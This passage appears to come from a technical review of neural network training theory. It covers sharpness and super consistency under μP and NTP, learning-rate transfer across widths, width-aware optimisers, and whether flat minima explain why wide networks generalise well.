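In μP, the scaled sharpness can follow almost the same curve at every width for most of training, even as the training losses of narrow and wide networks move apart. Noci and colleagues found this in 2024 and called it super consistency. They wanted to explain why the best learning rate in μP hardly changes as a network widens, although the loss keeps improving.

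### What super consistency requires

Let Q_N(t) be a quantity such as the loss or the sharpness, measured at time t in a network of width N. Let Q_∞(t) be its value in an infinitely wide network. The quantity is super consistent if it meets two conditions:

- At realistically large widths, Q_N(t) is close to Q_∞(t).
- The gap |Q_N(t) − Q_∞(t)| does not build up over a long period of training.

To compare widths, Noci and colleagues multiply the Hessian by γ². Here γ is the number by which they divide the output of an NTP network, so it is 1 in NTP and √N in μP. (The feature-learning strength, for which we used the same letter earlier, is this number divided by √N.) The learning rate is η = η₀γ², where η₀ does not depend on width. A training step is then

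θ ← θ − η₀γ²∇L,

which is the same as a step with learning rate η₀ on the loss γ²L. The Hessian of γ²L is γ²H, so this is the curvature to compare with η₀. In μP, the edge of stability for H itself is 2/(η₀N), which is 128 times lower at a width of 8,192 than at 64. For γ²H it is 2/η₀ at both widths.

### Image classifiers in μP and NTP

In their main experiment, Noci and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random alterations. They trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) at eight widths from 64 to 8,192 channels. In μP, the sharpness rose close to 2/η₀ and stayed there, and the curves for all widths nearly coincided. The training losses also matched at first, but later they were lower for the wider networks. In NTP, wider networks had lower sharpness, and the curves were far apart.

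In a second experiment, Noci and colleagues measured how the gaps change over time in a three-layer convolutional network in μP, trained for ten epochs with the cross-entropy loss. They used a network of width 4,096 in place of an infinitely wide one. They fitted each gap with a power of time, t^β, and the table gives the exponents.

| Width | Gap in training loss | Gap in largest NTK eigenvalue |
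|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.62 | 2.25 |
| 128 | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| 512 | 0.62 | 2.33 |

At an exponent of 2, doubling the training time makes the gap four times as large. The gap in sharpness shrank during training instead.

The loss gives the more convincing contrast because its gap grew while the loss was falling. The NTK's largest eigenvalue was rising, so its gap would have grown even if the percentage difference had stayed constant. The plots for both start after about the sixth epoch, so these exponents describe only a short stretch of training.

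### How much of the match comes from the edge of stability?

Sharpness matches across widths in μP partly because every width uses the same η₀, and self-stabilisation holds the scaled sharpness near 2/η₀. The shrinking gap in sharpness fits this explanation, and Noci and colleagues also suggest that the edge of stability attracts the sharpness.

The approach to the edge is a better test. In a one-epoch run without data augmentation, μP networks of every width reached the edge at a similar speed, while NTP networks took longer the wider they were. At fixed times during this run, the sharpness of the μP networks also quickly stopped depending on width. So the μP sharpness curves match before the edge, though the edge probably removes some of the remaining differences.

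Mini-batches complicate the comparison with 2/η₀. Noci and colleagues trained most networks with SGD and measured the sharpness on one fixed batch, which can differ from the sharpness of the full loss. When they also ran full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η₀, as expected, and changed similarly during training at every width.

### Why μP networks sharpen at every width

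Noci and colleagues attribute the difference between μP and NTP to feature learning. They tracked the largest eigenvalues of the two parts of the Hessian, G and R, in a two-layer linear network trained with the squared loss. In μP, G drove the early rise in sharpness in the same way at every width. In NTP, the rise became smaller as the network widened, because G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the NTK, which barely changes in a wide NTP network. As a further check, they froze every layer of a convolutional network except the last, so it could not learn features, and its sharpness changed little at any width.

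Under cross-entropy, G also contains the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. This matrix shrinks as the predictions become more confident. Noci and colleagues argue that it approaches the identity matrix, but their formula implies that it approaches zero. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the matrix's only nonzero eigenvalue is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99.

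The correction helps explain the second experiment. The sharpness can stay near 2/η₀ while the NTK keeps growing, as long as the predictions become more confident. If wider networks have lower losses because their predictions are more confident, their NTKs can differ from those of narrow networks at the same sharpness.

### A linear network in which width drops out

A two-layer linear network shows exactly where width enters the training dynamics. Noci and colleagues use D inputs and D training examples, each with a single nonzero entry. The hidden weights form a D × N matrix E, and the output weights are a list V of N numbers. Three quantities describe the network:

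- w = EV/(γ√(ND)) is the list of its D outputs.
- e = EEᵀ/(ND) is a D × D matrix that measures the size and overlap of the hidden weights belonging to different inputs.
- v = VᵀV/(ND) is a single number that measures the size of the output weights.

Let y be the list of targets and r = w − y the list of residuals. One step of gradient descent on the squared loss changes E by −η₀γrVᵀ/√(ND) and V by −η₀γEᵀr/√(ND). If we multiply out the new weights, E and V appear only in the combinations EV, EEᵀ and VᵀV, so w, e and v can be updated without knowing the individual weights. With κ = γ²/(ND), we can write the rules as

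w ← w − η₀(e + vI)r + κη₀²(w·r)r

e ← e − κη₀(rwᵀ + wrᵀ) + κη₀²v rrᵀ

v ← v − 2κη₀(w·r) + κη₀² rᵀer.

With 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the network has 1,010,000 weights, but these rules follow only 10,101 numbers.

The matrix e + vI is the scaled NTK, and the first rule is the usual NTK step plus a correction. Every term that changes e or v contains κ. In NTP, κ = 1/(ND), so these terms vanish as the network widens. In the infinite-width limit, e and v stay at their initial values and w evolves as in a linear model. In μP, γ² = N cancels the width and leaves κ = 1/D, so the rules are identical at every finite width.

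Width still affects the starting point in μP, because the random variation in the initial values of w, e and v shrinks as 1/√N.

We can use the rules to predict how much the sharpness grows. Suppose the outputs start at zero, e and v start at their average values, and the steps are very small. At a perfect fit, the scaled sharpness is then

√(4/D² + 4κ‖y‖²).

The table gives its value for 100 examples that all have a target of 1. The largest eigenvalue of the scaled NTK starts at 0.02 in every case.

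| Width N | Scaled sharpness at the fit, NTP | Scaled sharpness at the fit, μP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 2.0 |

The linear model therefore reproduces the main difference between the image classifiers, whose final sharpness falls with width in NTP and stays the same in μP. In this example, the μP value is also almost exactly the lowest scaled sharpness possible for a perfect fit.

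### What the linear model leaves open

Noci and colleagues also prove a bound on the final sharpness. It applies if training ends at a perfect fit that is marginally stable, meaning that small deviations along the steepest direction neither grow nor shrink. The scaled sharpness then lies between

2/η₀ and 2/η₀ + κη₀‖y‖².

In μP the extra term is η₀‖y‖²/D, which does not depend on width, while in NTP the term vanishes as the network widens. With the targets from the table and η₀ = 1, the range is 2 to 3 in μP and 2 to 2.0001 in NTP at a width of 10,000.

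The upper end can be tightened because its extra term comes from the correction κη₀²(w·r)r in the rule for w. This correction is quadratic in the residuals, so it has no effect on small deviations from a perfect fit. The sharpness at a marginally stable fit is therefore exactly 2/η₀, as it is for the single weight on a parabola.

The bound assumes, rather than shows, that training reaches the edge of stability. It also holds in NTP, so it can't by itself explain why the two parameterizations differ. The assumption fails in the table's NTP example at a width of 10,000, where the sharpness ends at 0.028, far below the edge of 2 for η₀ = 1.

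The update rules also do not prove that the sharpness follows the same curve at every width. Noci and colleagues note that the random differences at the start remain, and they do not calculate how quickly the curves converge as N grows. The sharpness can also differ from the largest NTK eigenvalue by up to √κ‖r‖ before the network fits the data. In the μP example, this bound is 1 at the start, when the largest NTK eigenvalue is 0.02. Nearly all the initial sharpness comes from R, so the sharpness only doubles during training, while the NTK eigenvalue grows a hundredfold.

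More seriously, the model does not explain why the sharpness should match better than the loss. The loss is ½‖r‖² and the NTK is e + vI, so both depend only on w, e and v. If these evolve in the same way at every width, the loss and the NTK must match too, but in the convolutional networks they did not. Noci and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of width is less apparent in the linear model, which they attribute to the simple functions it can represent.

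### Larger datasets, transformers and Adam

Noci and colleagues trained residual networks of different widths for ten epochs on Tiny-ImageNet and for one epoch on ImageNet. On both datasets, the sharpness became independent of width during training.

They also tested Adam, rescaling the Hessian by Adam's step size for each weight and by μP's learning rate for each layer. The sharpness curves matched across widths in three-layer convolutional networks trained with Adam or AdamW.

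There is less evidence for language models. Noci and colleagues trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that its sharpness was similar across widths. But this model had only two layers and read 35 tokens at a time. They did not go beyond this scale because estimating the Hessian takes too much computation.

Their vision transformer and a second GPT-2 experiment varied depth instead of width, and there the sharpness curves did not match.

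### Where the match breaks down

The failures with depth occurred in residual networks whose blocks contain several layers. Each block adds a correction to its input, and an extension of μP called Depth-μP multiplies this correction by 1/√L, where L is the depth. With one layer per block, the sharpness curves of convolutional networks matched across depths, even though deeper networks settled further below 2/η₀. This is evidence that the curves can match without being held at the edge of stability. With two layers per block, the curves separated during training. Transformer blocks always contain several layers, and the curves also separated for the vision transformer and GPT-2. A possible explanation from earlier theory is that, under Depth-μP, a very deep network learns features overall, but training within each block is lazy.

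Smaller eigenvalues of the Hessian match less closely across widths than the largest one. In the three-layer convolutional network, Noci and colleagues tracked three of the ten largest eigenvalues. The lower ones depended on width early in training and settled at lower values in narrow networks. The trace also depended on width at first but later approached a common value. In a test with six-layer networks, the curvature along the gradient followed nearly the same curve at every width. Super consistency is therefore a claim about a few steep directions, and the rest of the loss surface can still change with width.

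The match between widths can also end late in training. Under cross-entropy, the final fall in sharpness began earlier in wider networks, and the best learning rate shifted slightly at the same time. Randomly altering the training images delays the fall, which may be one reason the curves in the main experiment stayed together for 50 epochs.

In SP with a fixed learning rate, the sharpness curves differed across widths from the start. In the linear model, the update rules don't contain the width in either SP or μP, but the curves differ in SP because the diagonal entries of e start at about N/D instead of 1/D. With 100 inputs, these entries start at about 10 at a width of 1,000 and 1,000 at a width of 100,000. Keeping the linear model stable would require a learning rate proportional to 1/N, which makes SP networks lazy as they widen.

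Noci and colleagues partly fixed the SP runs by gradually increasing the learning rate over the first 1,000 or 2,000 steps. This let the convolutional networks move away from the high initial curvature and reach the edge of stability.

### Later tests

Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a small scale in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, using full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss. For μP networks of width 100, 200 and 400, they plotted sharpness against the learning rate. At small learning rates, the networks stayed below the edge of stability, and sharpness was roughly constant and similar at all three widths. At larger rates, it fell along the 2/η curve. The results lined up across widths once the learning rate was rescaled in proportion to the width N.

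Under a parameterization like NTP, Matveev and colleagues found that sharpness at widths of 200, 400 and 600 was highest at initialisation and did not follow 2/η. This agrees with the lack of sharpening that Noci and colleagues found in wide NTP networks. But the widths differ by at most a factor of four, and the study compared summary values for each run, so it can't show whether the curves stay together throughout training.

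*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) extends the linear analysis to deeper networks. In its theory, the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples grow in fixed proportion, so width can still affect how well the network learns. In a linear network with two hidden layers, training eventually pushes an eigenvalue out of the random bulk. In μP, the largest NTK eigenvalue then grows towards the edge of stability at nearly the same speed whatever the ratio of width to number of inputs. In NTP, its growth depends strongly on this ratio and slows as wide networks approach the lazy limit.

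This supports the contrast between μP and NTP but seems to conflict with the growing NTK gap in the convolutional networks. The different losses may explain this. Under the squared loss, the largest NTK eigenvalue must match the sharpness near a perfect fit, whereas under cross-entropy the two can differ.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, accept that the largest Hessian eigenvalues converge quickly with width in μP, but consider their connection to the best learning rate unclear.

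The number of outputs may also limit how far these results extend. Lauditi and colleagues examined the singular values of weight matrices in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. A few large values separated from a bulk that stayed the same, and they evolved similarly at widths from 256 to 2,048. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, training changed the bulk. Training also changed the bulk in GPT-style models with six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens. The simple picture of a few learned directions on top of a fixed random background therefore fails for these language models. But the measurements are of the weights, not the Hessian, so they don't show that sharpness depends on width in language models.

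Lauditi and colleagues analysed this case in a linear network whose number of outputs grows with its width, though only for one training step. The largest eigenvalue they calculate, which comes from the weights, still converges as the network widens, but the network may have to be very wide before the eigenvalue is close to its limit. For a two-layer network with as many outputs as inputs and a feature-learning strength of 1, their formula gives an eigenvalue about 15% above its limit when the network is ten times as wide as its input, and 1.5% above when it is a hundred times as wide.

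## Does equal curvature explain why a learning rate carries over to wider networks?

In μP, the best learning rate for a narrow network is often close to the best one for a much wider network. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned this learning rate transfer into a tuning method, in which one tries many rates on a small model and then trains the large model once with the best of them. The compute needed for a training run grows roughly as the square of the width, so one run at width 8,192 takes about as much compute as 4,096 runs at width 128. Hayou (2026) notes in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the method has worked for language models on the scale of GPT-3, but that other studies of language and image-generation models had mixed results.

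### The argument from curvature

Noci and colleagues proposed an explanation based on super consistency. The scaled sharpness in μP is nearly the same at every width, so the stability limit on the base learning rate η₀ is too. If the best rate is always the same fraction of that limit, it should also be nearly the same at every width.

Ghosh and colleagues doubt the last step, which is the weakest. Sharpness limits how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable, but the best rate is the one that gives the lowest loss after a given number of steps, and that also depends on the curvature in other directions.

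The argument is also partly circular, because at the edge of stability the learning rate itself sets the sharpness. Networks of different widths then match in sharpness at every learning rate that reaches the edge, so we can't use this match to identify the best rate.

Two losses can have the same sharpness but different best learning rates. In the first section's example, a quadratic loss with curvatures of 20 and 1, the stability limit is 0.1. After many steps, most of the remaining loss comes from the direction that converges more slowly, so the best rate makes both directions converge equally fast. That rate is 2/(20 + 1), or about 0.095, and each step leaves about 90% of the distance to the minimum. If we raise the smaller curvature from 1 to 10, the sharpness and the stability limit stay the same, but the best rate falls to 2/(20 + 10), or about 0.067.

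The best learning rate can also stay the same while the sharpness changes. Changing the curvatures from 20 and 10 to 22 and 8 raises the sharpness by 10% but leaves their sum, and therefore the best rate, unchanged. The loss differs because each step leaves 47% of the distance to the minimum instead of 33%.

*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the same rule holds for a linear network trained for many steps. The network's best learning rate approaches 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest nonzero curvatures that affect the fit.

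### How quickly does the best rate settle?

The theory behind μP predicts that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as the width grows, but not how quickly. Ghosh and colleagues measure the speed of this convergence with three gaps. Let φ_N(η) be the final loss of a network of width N trained with base learning rate η, and let η_N be its best base learning rate. φ_∞ and η_∞ are the same quantities for an infinitely wide network.

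- The loss gap, a = |φ_N(η_N) − φ_∞(η_∞)|, is the difference in loss when each network uses its own best rate.
- The hyperparameter gap, b = |η_N − η_∞|, is the difference between the two best rates.
- The transfer gap, c = φ_∞(η_N) − φ_∞(η_∞), is the loss that the infinitely wide network gives up by using the narrow network's best rate.

Transfer is "fast" if c shrinks faster than a, so that the cost of not retuning becomes negligible compared with the benefit of width.

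Some transfer comes for free. Suppose the curves φ_N and φ_∞ never differ by more than about a. Since η_N is the best rate at width N,

φ_∞(η_N) ≤ φ_N(η_N) + a ≤ φ_N(η_∞) + a ≤ φ_∞(η_∞) + 2a.

The transfer gap c is therefore at most 2a. Near its minimum, φ_∞ is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so c is proportional to b². Together, these mean that b shrinks at least as fast as √a. If a falls as N^(−α) and b as N^(−β), then c falls as N^(−2β), and transfer is fast exactly when β > α/2.

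The table shows how much each gap shrinks when the width goes from 100 to 10,000, for α = ½ and two values of β.

| | Loss gap | Hyperparameter gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = ¼ (not fast) | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| β = 1 (fast) | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the same condition determines whether tuning a small network and transferring the settings uses compute more efficiently than tuning the final network directly. With α = ½, β = 1 and one setting to tune, using 10,000 times as much compute reduces the excess loss 7.7-fold with direct tuning and 10-fold with transfer. With three settings, the reductions are 5.3-fold and 10-fold. With β = ¼, transfer has no advantage.

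### When the best rate drifts

Ghosh and colleagues found both fast and slow transfer in small examples. In the fast case, the model had a fixed random hidden layer, and they tuned the penalty on the output weights instead of a learning rate. The loss gap and the hyperparameter gap both fell as 1/N, so the transfer gap fell as 1/N².

The slow case was a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained in μP with Adam to classify whether points in 64 dimensions lay outside a sphere that contained half of them. The best learning rate kept increasing with width, and b shrank only about as fast as √a. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this is because the network has to be extremely wide to represent the sphere well.

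A third example shows that agreement between narrow networks can be misleading. Another ReLU network with one hidden layer learned a target that depended on only some directions of its input. The best learning rate jumped at width 8,192, and the rate that had been best for narrower networks was clearly suboptimal for wider ones.

So μP alone does not guarantee fast transfer. Testing the curvature explanation on these examples would also require checking whether the scaled sharpness matched across widths while the best learning rate changed.

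### The part of learning that sets the rate

The learning rate transferred much better in a four-layer transformer that Ghosh and colleagues trained with Adam on Wikipedia text, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The best rate at width 128 was essentially the best at every width, even though the loss was still improving as the width N increased. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank slowly, as about N^(−0.52).

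To explain this, they split the fall in loss into contributions from different directions. They first averaged the weights over recent steps to remove oscillations. The change in loss at each step was then close to the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. For a weight matrix with gradient G and change ΔW, they computed the eigenvalues of

½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG).

These eigenvalues add up to the matrix's contribution to the change in loss. Adding only the k largest in absolute value, over all steps and matrices, gives the part of the change that comes from the k most important directions.

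With k = 60, this part accounted for most of the fall in loss and was nearly the same at every width. The rest of the fall was larger in wider networks, especially late in training, but changed little with the learning rate near the optimum. The best learning rate therefore depended mainly on the first part, and the benefit of width came from the rest.

This resembles super consistency, where the curvature along a few sharp directions also matches across widths while the rest of the Hessian varies. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may depend only on the top Hessian eigenvalues, while the loss may depend on all of them. But the directions that reduce the loss most need not be the sharpest. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that movement along the sharpest directions mostly produces oscillations, which their averaging removes.

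The split also suggests when transfer might fail. In a network with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues ranked the images by how many directions contributed to learning them. The best learning rate was nearly the same at every width for the easiest quarter of the images, but it fell as the network widened for the hardest 5%. A rate tuned on the average loss of a small model could therefore be a poor choice for a large model used mostly on hard cases.

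Muon is an optimiser that sets all the singular values of each update to 1, so every direction gets a step of the same size. On the same transformer and text, its best learning rate moved more with width than Adam's did, and the best rate from width 128 was suboptimal in the widest networks. Muon spread the fall in loss over many more directions, so only about the first ten contributed the same amount at every width. It still reached a lower loss than Adam overall. In a GPT-2 model trained on web pages, Muon's best rate also shifted with width, but the loss was so flat around the optimum that transferring the rate barely raised it.

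Ghosh and colleagues then tried Dion, a related optimiser that can limit the number of directions it equalises. Transfer improved greatly when they capped this number at 128 instead of letting it grow with width. But the split of the loss looked much the same as it did for Muon, so their explanation does not fully account for the improvement.

### What the proofs for linear networks cover

Hayou proved that the best learning rate converges as width grows in deep linear networks under μP. Only the L hidden matrices are trained, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, while the first and last layers keep their random initial values. The theorem requires Ky ≠ 0, where y is the vector of m targets and K is the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by the input dimension.

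After one step, the output of a very wide network is linear in the learning rate. Its outputs on the training data are (ηL/m)Ky, so the loss is a parabola in η, with its minimum at

η_∞ = (m/L) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖².

The best rate at width N differs from its infinite-width value by at most order 1/√N. The formula is 1 divided by the curvature along the gradient, which depends on the targets as well as on the largest eigenvalue. For curvatures of 20 and 1 and a target with equal components along both, the formula gives 0.052, compared with 0.095 for a long run. The best rate nearly doubles with longer training, although the stability limit stays at 0.1.

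After more steps, the output is a complicated polynomial in η, but its coefficients still converge as the network widens. If the limiting loss has a single best rate, the best rate at width N converges to that rate as N grows. Hayou does not prove how quickly the best rate converges beyond the first step, so the theorem does not show that transfer is fast in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues.

Hayou proved that in SP, the best learning rate for the first step falls to zero as the width grows. Hayou also states that in NTP this rate grows without limit, but that does not fit the scaling of the model. The NTK of this network stays of order 1 in NTP, so for a single training example, the best rate for the first step should settle at a constant, as in μP. The first step alone therefore can't explain why learning rates transfer better in μP than in NTP.

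Experiments suggest that learning rates also transfer in nonlinear networks. Hayou trained ReLU networks of depth 3, 9 and 27 in μP with Adam, and the best learning rate after 20 steps stayed nearly constant as width increased. At depth 9, the range of nearly optimal rates was broader after 100 steps, which makes transfer easier because the exact rate matters less.

Larger models usually train for longer, so a useful theory should also let the number of steps T grow with the width. Sakai and Imaizumi do this for a linear network with one trainable hidden matrix. They keep the dataset fixed and assume that the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of K, λ₁ and λᵣ, each occur once, and that the targets have a component along both corresponding eigenvectors. Under these assumptions, they prove that transfer is fast if T grows more slowly than √N.

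With q = (λ₁ − λᵣ)/(λ₁ + λᵣ), the three gaps scale as

a ~ Tq^(2T−1)/√N, b ~ 1/√N, c ~ T²q^(2T−2)/N,

and so c/a scales as T/(q√N). In their simulations, K has eigenvalues of 7, 4, 2 and 1, which gives q = 0.75. For ten steps, T/(q√N) is about 0.13 at a width of 10,000 and 0.013 at a width of one million. For 100 steps at a width of 10,000 it is 1.3, so we can't expect the transfer gap to be small compared with the loss gap. In simulations at widths from 256 to about one million, the gaps shrank at close to the predicted rates.

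Transfer is not fast if all the eigenvalues of K are equal. A single learning rate then suits every direction, and the infinitely wide network fits the data in one step. The loss gap and the transfer gap both shrink as N^(−T), so neither becomes negligible compared with the other. This is harmless in practice, since both gaps are tiny and the best learning rate still converges. But this case shows that concentrating the fall in loss in a few directions is not enough for fast transfer, because every update in this model reduces the loss along a single direction, whether or not transfer is fast.

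The network is also exactly linear in its trainable weights, so its curvature never changes during training. The theorem therefore can't show how progressive sharpening or the edge of stability affects transfer.

### Why SP allows larger rates than 1/N

In SP, the best learning rate in practice often falls with width N only as about 1/√N, while older theory predicts 1/N. At a width of 10,000, the two scalings differ by a factor of 100. Haas and colleagues use a single training step to show why cross-entropy allows the larger rates.

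The last layer computes f = Σ vᵢhᵢ, where the N hidden activations hᵢ are of order 1. One step of SGD changes each output weight by −ηχhᵢ, where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The output therefore changes by about −ηNχ. If N = 10,000 and η = 1/√N = 0.01, this is −100χ.

Under the squared loss, χ is the residual f − y. If a residual of 1 changes the output by 100, the next residual is about 100 and changes the output by 10,000, so the output keeps growing and training fails. Under cross-entropy, χ is the predicted probability minus the target, which lies between −1 and 1. The output can still change by 100 in one step, but the next change is no larger, and the gradients that reach the hidden layers stay bounded. Haas and colleagues call this controlled divergence.

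The hidden layers set the next limit on the learning rate η. The error reaches a hidden unit through an output weight of order 1/√N, and the unit sums over N inputs. One step therefore changes the unit's weighted sum by about η × (1/√N) × N = η√N, which stays bounded only if η falls at least as fast as 1/√N. This gives three ranges of learning rates for deep networks trained with SGD.

| Learning rate | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
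|---|---|---|
| 1/N or lower | Stable, but features stop changing | Stable, but features stop changing |
| Above 1/N, up to 1/√N | Outputs diverge, hidden layers stay stable | Outputs and hidden layers diverge |
| Above 1/√N | Outputs and hidden layers diverge | Outputs and hidden layers diverge |

A network with a single hidden layer has no weight matrix between hidden layers, so under cross-entropy loss it can train at a learning rate that does not fall as width grows.

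The predictions agreed well with experiments. On handwritten digits, Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate in deep networks fell roughly as 1/N with the squared loss and as 1/√N with cross-entropy. The best rate also fell as 1/√N in GPT-style language models of width up to 4,096, trained with SGD and cross-entropy. With Adam, it fell almost as fast as 1/N if the normalisation layers had no trainable parameters, and closer to 1/√N if they did.

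Haas and colleagues rejected the catapult effect as an explanation, because the higher limit that it allows in SP still falls as 1/N.

They also tested a suggestion by Everett and colleagues that weight updates become less aligned with the activations during long training, which would slow the growth of the outputs. In transformers, the alignment weakened over about 2,000 batches but depended little on width. The mismatch with theory was also larger in networks with one hidden layer, trained on each example only once, so it can build up without great depth or long training.

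An experiment by Haas and colleagues contradicts the last step of the curvature argument. They trained networks on image data with SP's initial weights and μP's learning rate for each layer, a combination that Everett and colleagues had recommended. As width increased, the highest stable rate hardly changed but the best rate fell, so the best rate was not a fixed fraction of the stability limit.

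On language data, Everett and colleagues had found that learning rates did transfer with the same combination. Haas and colleagues explain this by the number of outputs, C. The initial output weights amplify changes in the last hidden layer by a factor of up to about 1 + √(N/C), where N is the width. For an image classifier with ten classes, this factor grows from 6 to 21 between widths of 256 and 4,096. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it grows only from 1.07 to 1.29. Haas and colleagues expect transfer to break down in language models too once the width greatly exceeds the vocabulary size.

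In most of their other experiments with deep networks, the best learning rate followed the stability limit at large widths, most closely in transformers. The stability limit is therefore often a good guide to how the best rate changes with width, but initial sharpness is a poor predictor of that limit under cross-entropy.

### Optimisers designed for width-independent smoothness

Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, instead choose the optimiser so that a bound on curvature does not depend on width. Their measure is the smoothness constant, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change within a region of weight space. It resembles sharpness, but it covers a whole region and can use any norm to measure step size. If the constant is S and the gradient has size g, a step of size g/S lowers the loss by at least g²/(2S). If S does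 not grow with width, neither this step nor the guaranteed decrease in loss has to shrink.

Many optimisers correspond to a particular norm. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, changes every weight by the same amount, so its norm is the largest entry of the update matrix in absolute value. Muon's norm is the largest singular value. Row normalisation rescales the gradient of each unit's incoming weights to a fixed length, so its norm is the length of the longest row.

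These norms do not combine well across layers because they grow differently with width. A vector of N ones has a largest entry of 1, a length of √N and a sum of N. Xu and colleagues therefore replace sums with averages and use

((1/N) Σ |xᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

which equals 1 for this vector whatever the value of p. If p is the exponent for a layer's inputs and q the one for its outputs, they prove that the smoothness constant grows no faster than N to the power max(0, 2/q − 1/p). For row normalisation, q is infinite and the constant does not grow. For Muon, p = q = 2, and the bound grows as √N.

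The growth comes from the nonlinearity, whose second derivative multiplies the changes in the hidden units by each other. Suppose N = 10,000 units change by a root-mean-square amount of 1. If every unit changes by 1, the squared changes also have a root mean square of 1. If only one unit changes, it must change by 100, so its squared change is 10,000 and the root mean square of the squared changes is 100, or √N. An infinite q prevents this growth by limiting the largest change in any unit.

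For sign descent and Adam, the analysis gives the same learning rate rule as μP. Xu and colleagues applied it to row and column normalisation to build an optimiser called MOGA. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models trained with MOGA, the best peak learning rate was nearly the same at different widths. The row-normalised version performed about as well as Muon or better, and its advantage was clearest late in long training runs.

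The √N for Muon is a worst-case bound. It is consistent with the shifts in the best learning rate that Ghosh and colleagues observed, but it does not show that the curvature during training with Muon grows with width.

The guarantee for row normalisation is also limited to weights whose norm is below a constant. For p = 2, the rows of a hidden matrix can be no longer than about 1/√N, but initialising with random entries of variance 1/N, as in SP, gives rows of length about 1. To cover this initialisation, the constant has to grow as √N, which makes the smoothness bound depend on width. Weight decay gradually shrinks the initial random weights, so the guarantee may apply later in training.

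## Do wide networks generalise better because their minima are flatter?

A common explanation for the success of wide networks has two premises and a conclusion:

- Wider networks reach flatter minima.
- Flatter minima generalise better, meaning that the loss on new data stays closer to the training loss.
- Therefore, wide networks generalise better because their minima are flatter.

Whether wider networks have flatter minima depends on the sharpness measure and the parameterization. In the toy model, sharpness grows with width in SP and falls in μP, while scaled sharpness stays constant in both.

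Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Width might flatten the minima but improve generalisation in some other way, for example by averaging out random variation as an ensemble does. Most of the research concerns the second premise.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

PAC-Bayes bounds give the best general argument that flat minima generalise. They limit the loss on new data for a network with some randomness in its weights. Cheng and colleagues set out the argument in steps:

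1. Before looking at the data, choose a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior.
2. Train the network, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every trained weight. Call the resulting distribution Q.
3. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

   new loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

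Both losses are averages over the noise, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P. For small noise, the average training loss is about L(ŵ) + ½σ² tr(H), where ŵ is the list of trained weights and tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. If the prior P is a Gaussian with the same σ centred on w₀, then KL = ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

A flatter minimum tolerates more noise for the same training loss, and more noise makes KL smaller. But KL also depends on how far the trained weights are from w₀, so flatness alone does not determine the bound.

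The toy model shows how much this matters for width. Suppose we train it in NTP on 50,000 examples with a mean squared input of 1, average the loss over the examples and cap it at 1. With σ = 0.1, the noise raises the training loss by about 0.01 at any width. For δ = 0.05, the bounds on the new loss are:

| Centre of the prior | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0.33 | 3.2 |
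| The initial weights | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The sharpness is 2 in every case. With a prior centred on zero, the bound gets worse with width because a wider network has more weights. At a width of 10,000, the bound is useless because it is no lower than 1, the maximum possible loss. With a prior centred on the initial weights, width doesn't affect the bound because training moves the weights a distance of only about 1.

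A flatter minimum can come with a worse generalisation guarantee. In μP, the sharpness of the trained model falls a hundredfold between these widths, but the bound centred on the initial weights rises from about 0.03 to 0.05 if we again choose σ so that the noise raises the training loss by 0.01. The bound rises because the weights move further in total.

The best-known early evidence for the second premise came from work on batch size. As Andriushchenko and colleagues recount, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar and colleagues, 2017) showed that the worse performance of large-batch SGD on new data was correlated with sharper minima. But the paper compared batch sizes, not widths, and Li and colleagues found that weight decay can reverse the trend.

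### What a stable minimum implies about the function

Another theory is based on the learning rate. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only at minima with a sharpness of at most 2/η. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this limits how jagged the learned function can be.

Write the network as

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x − bₖ) + β,

and let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over the examples. Each hidden unit puts a fold in the function where wₖ·x = bₖ, and the slope changes there by |vₖ|‖wₖ‖. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that every stable perfect fit satisfies

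W = Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½.

Here gₖ depends only on the training inputs and the position of the fold. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry had proved the version for one-dimensional inputs in 2021.

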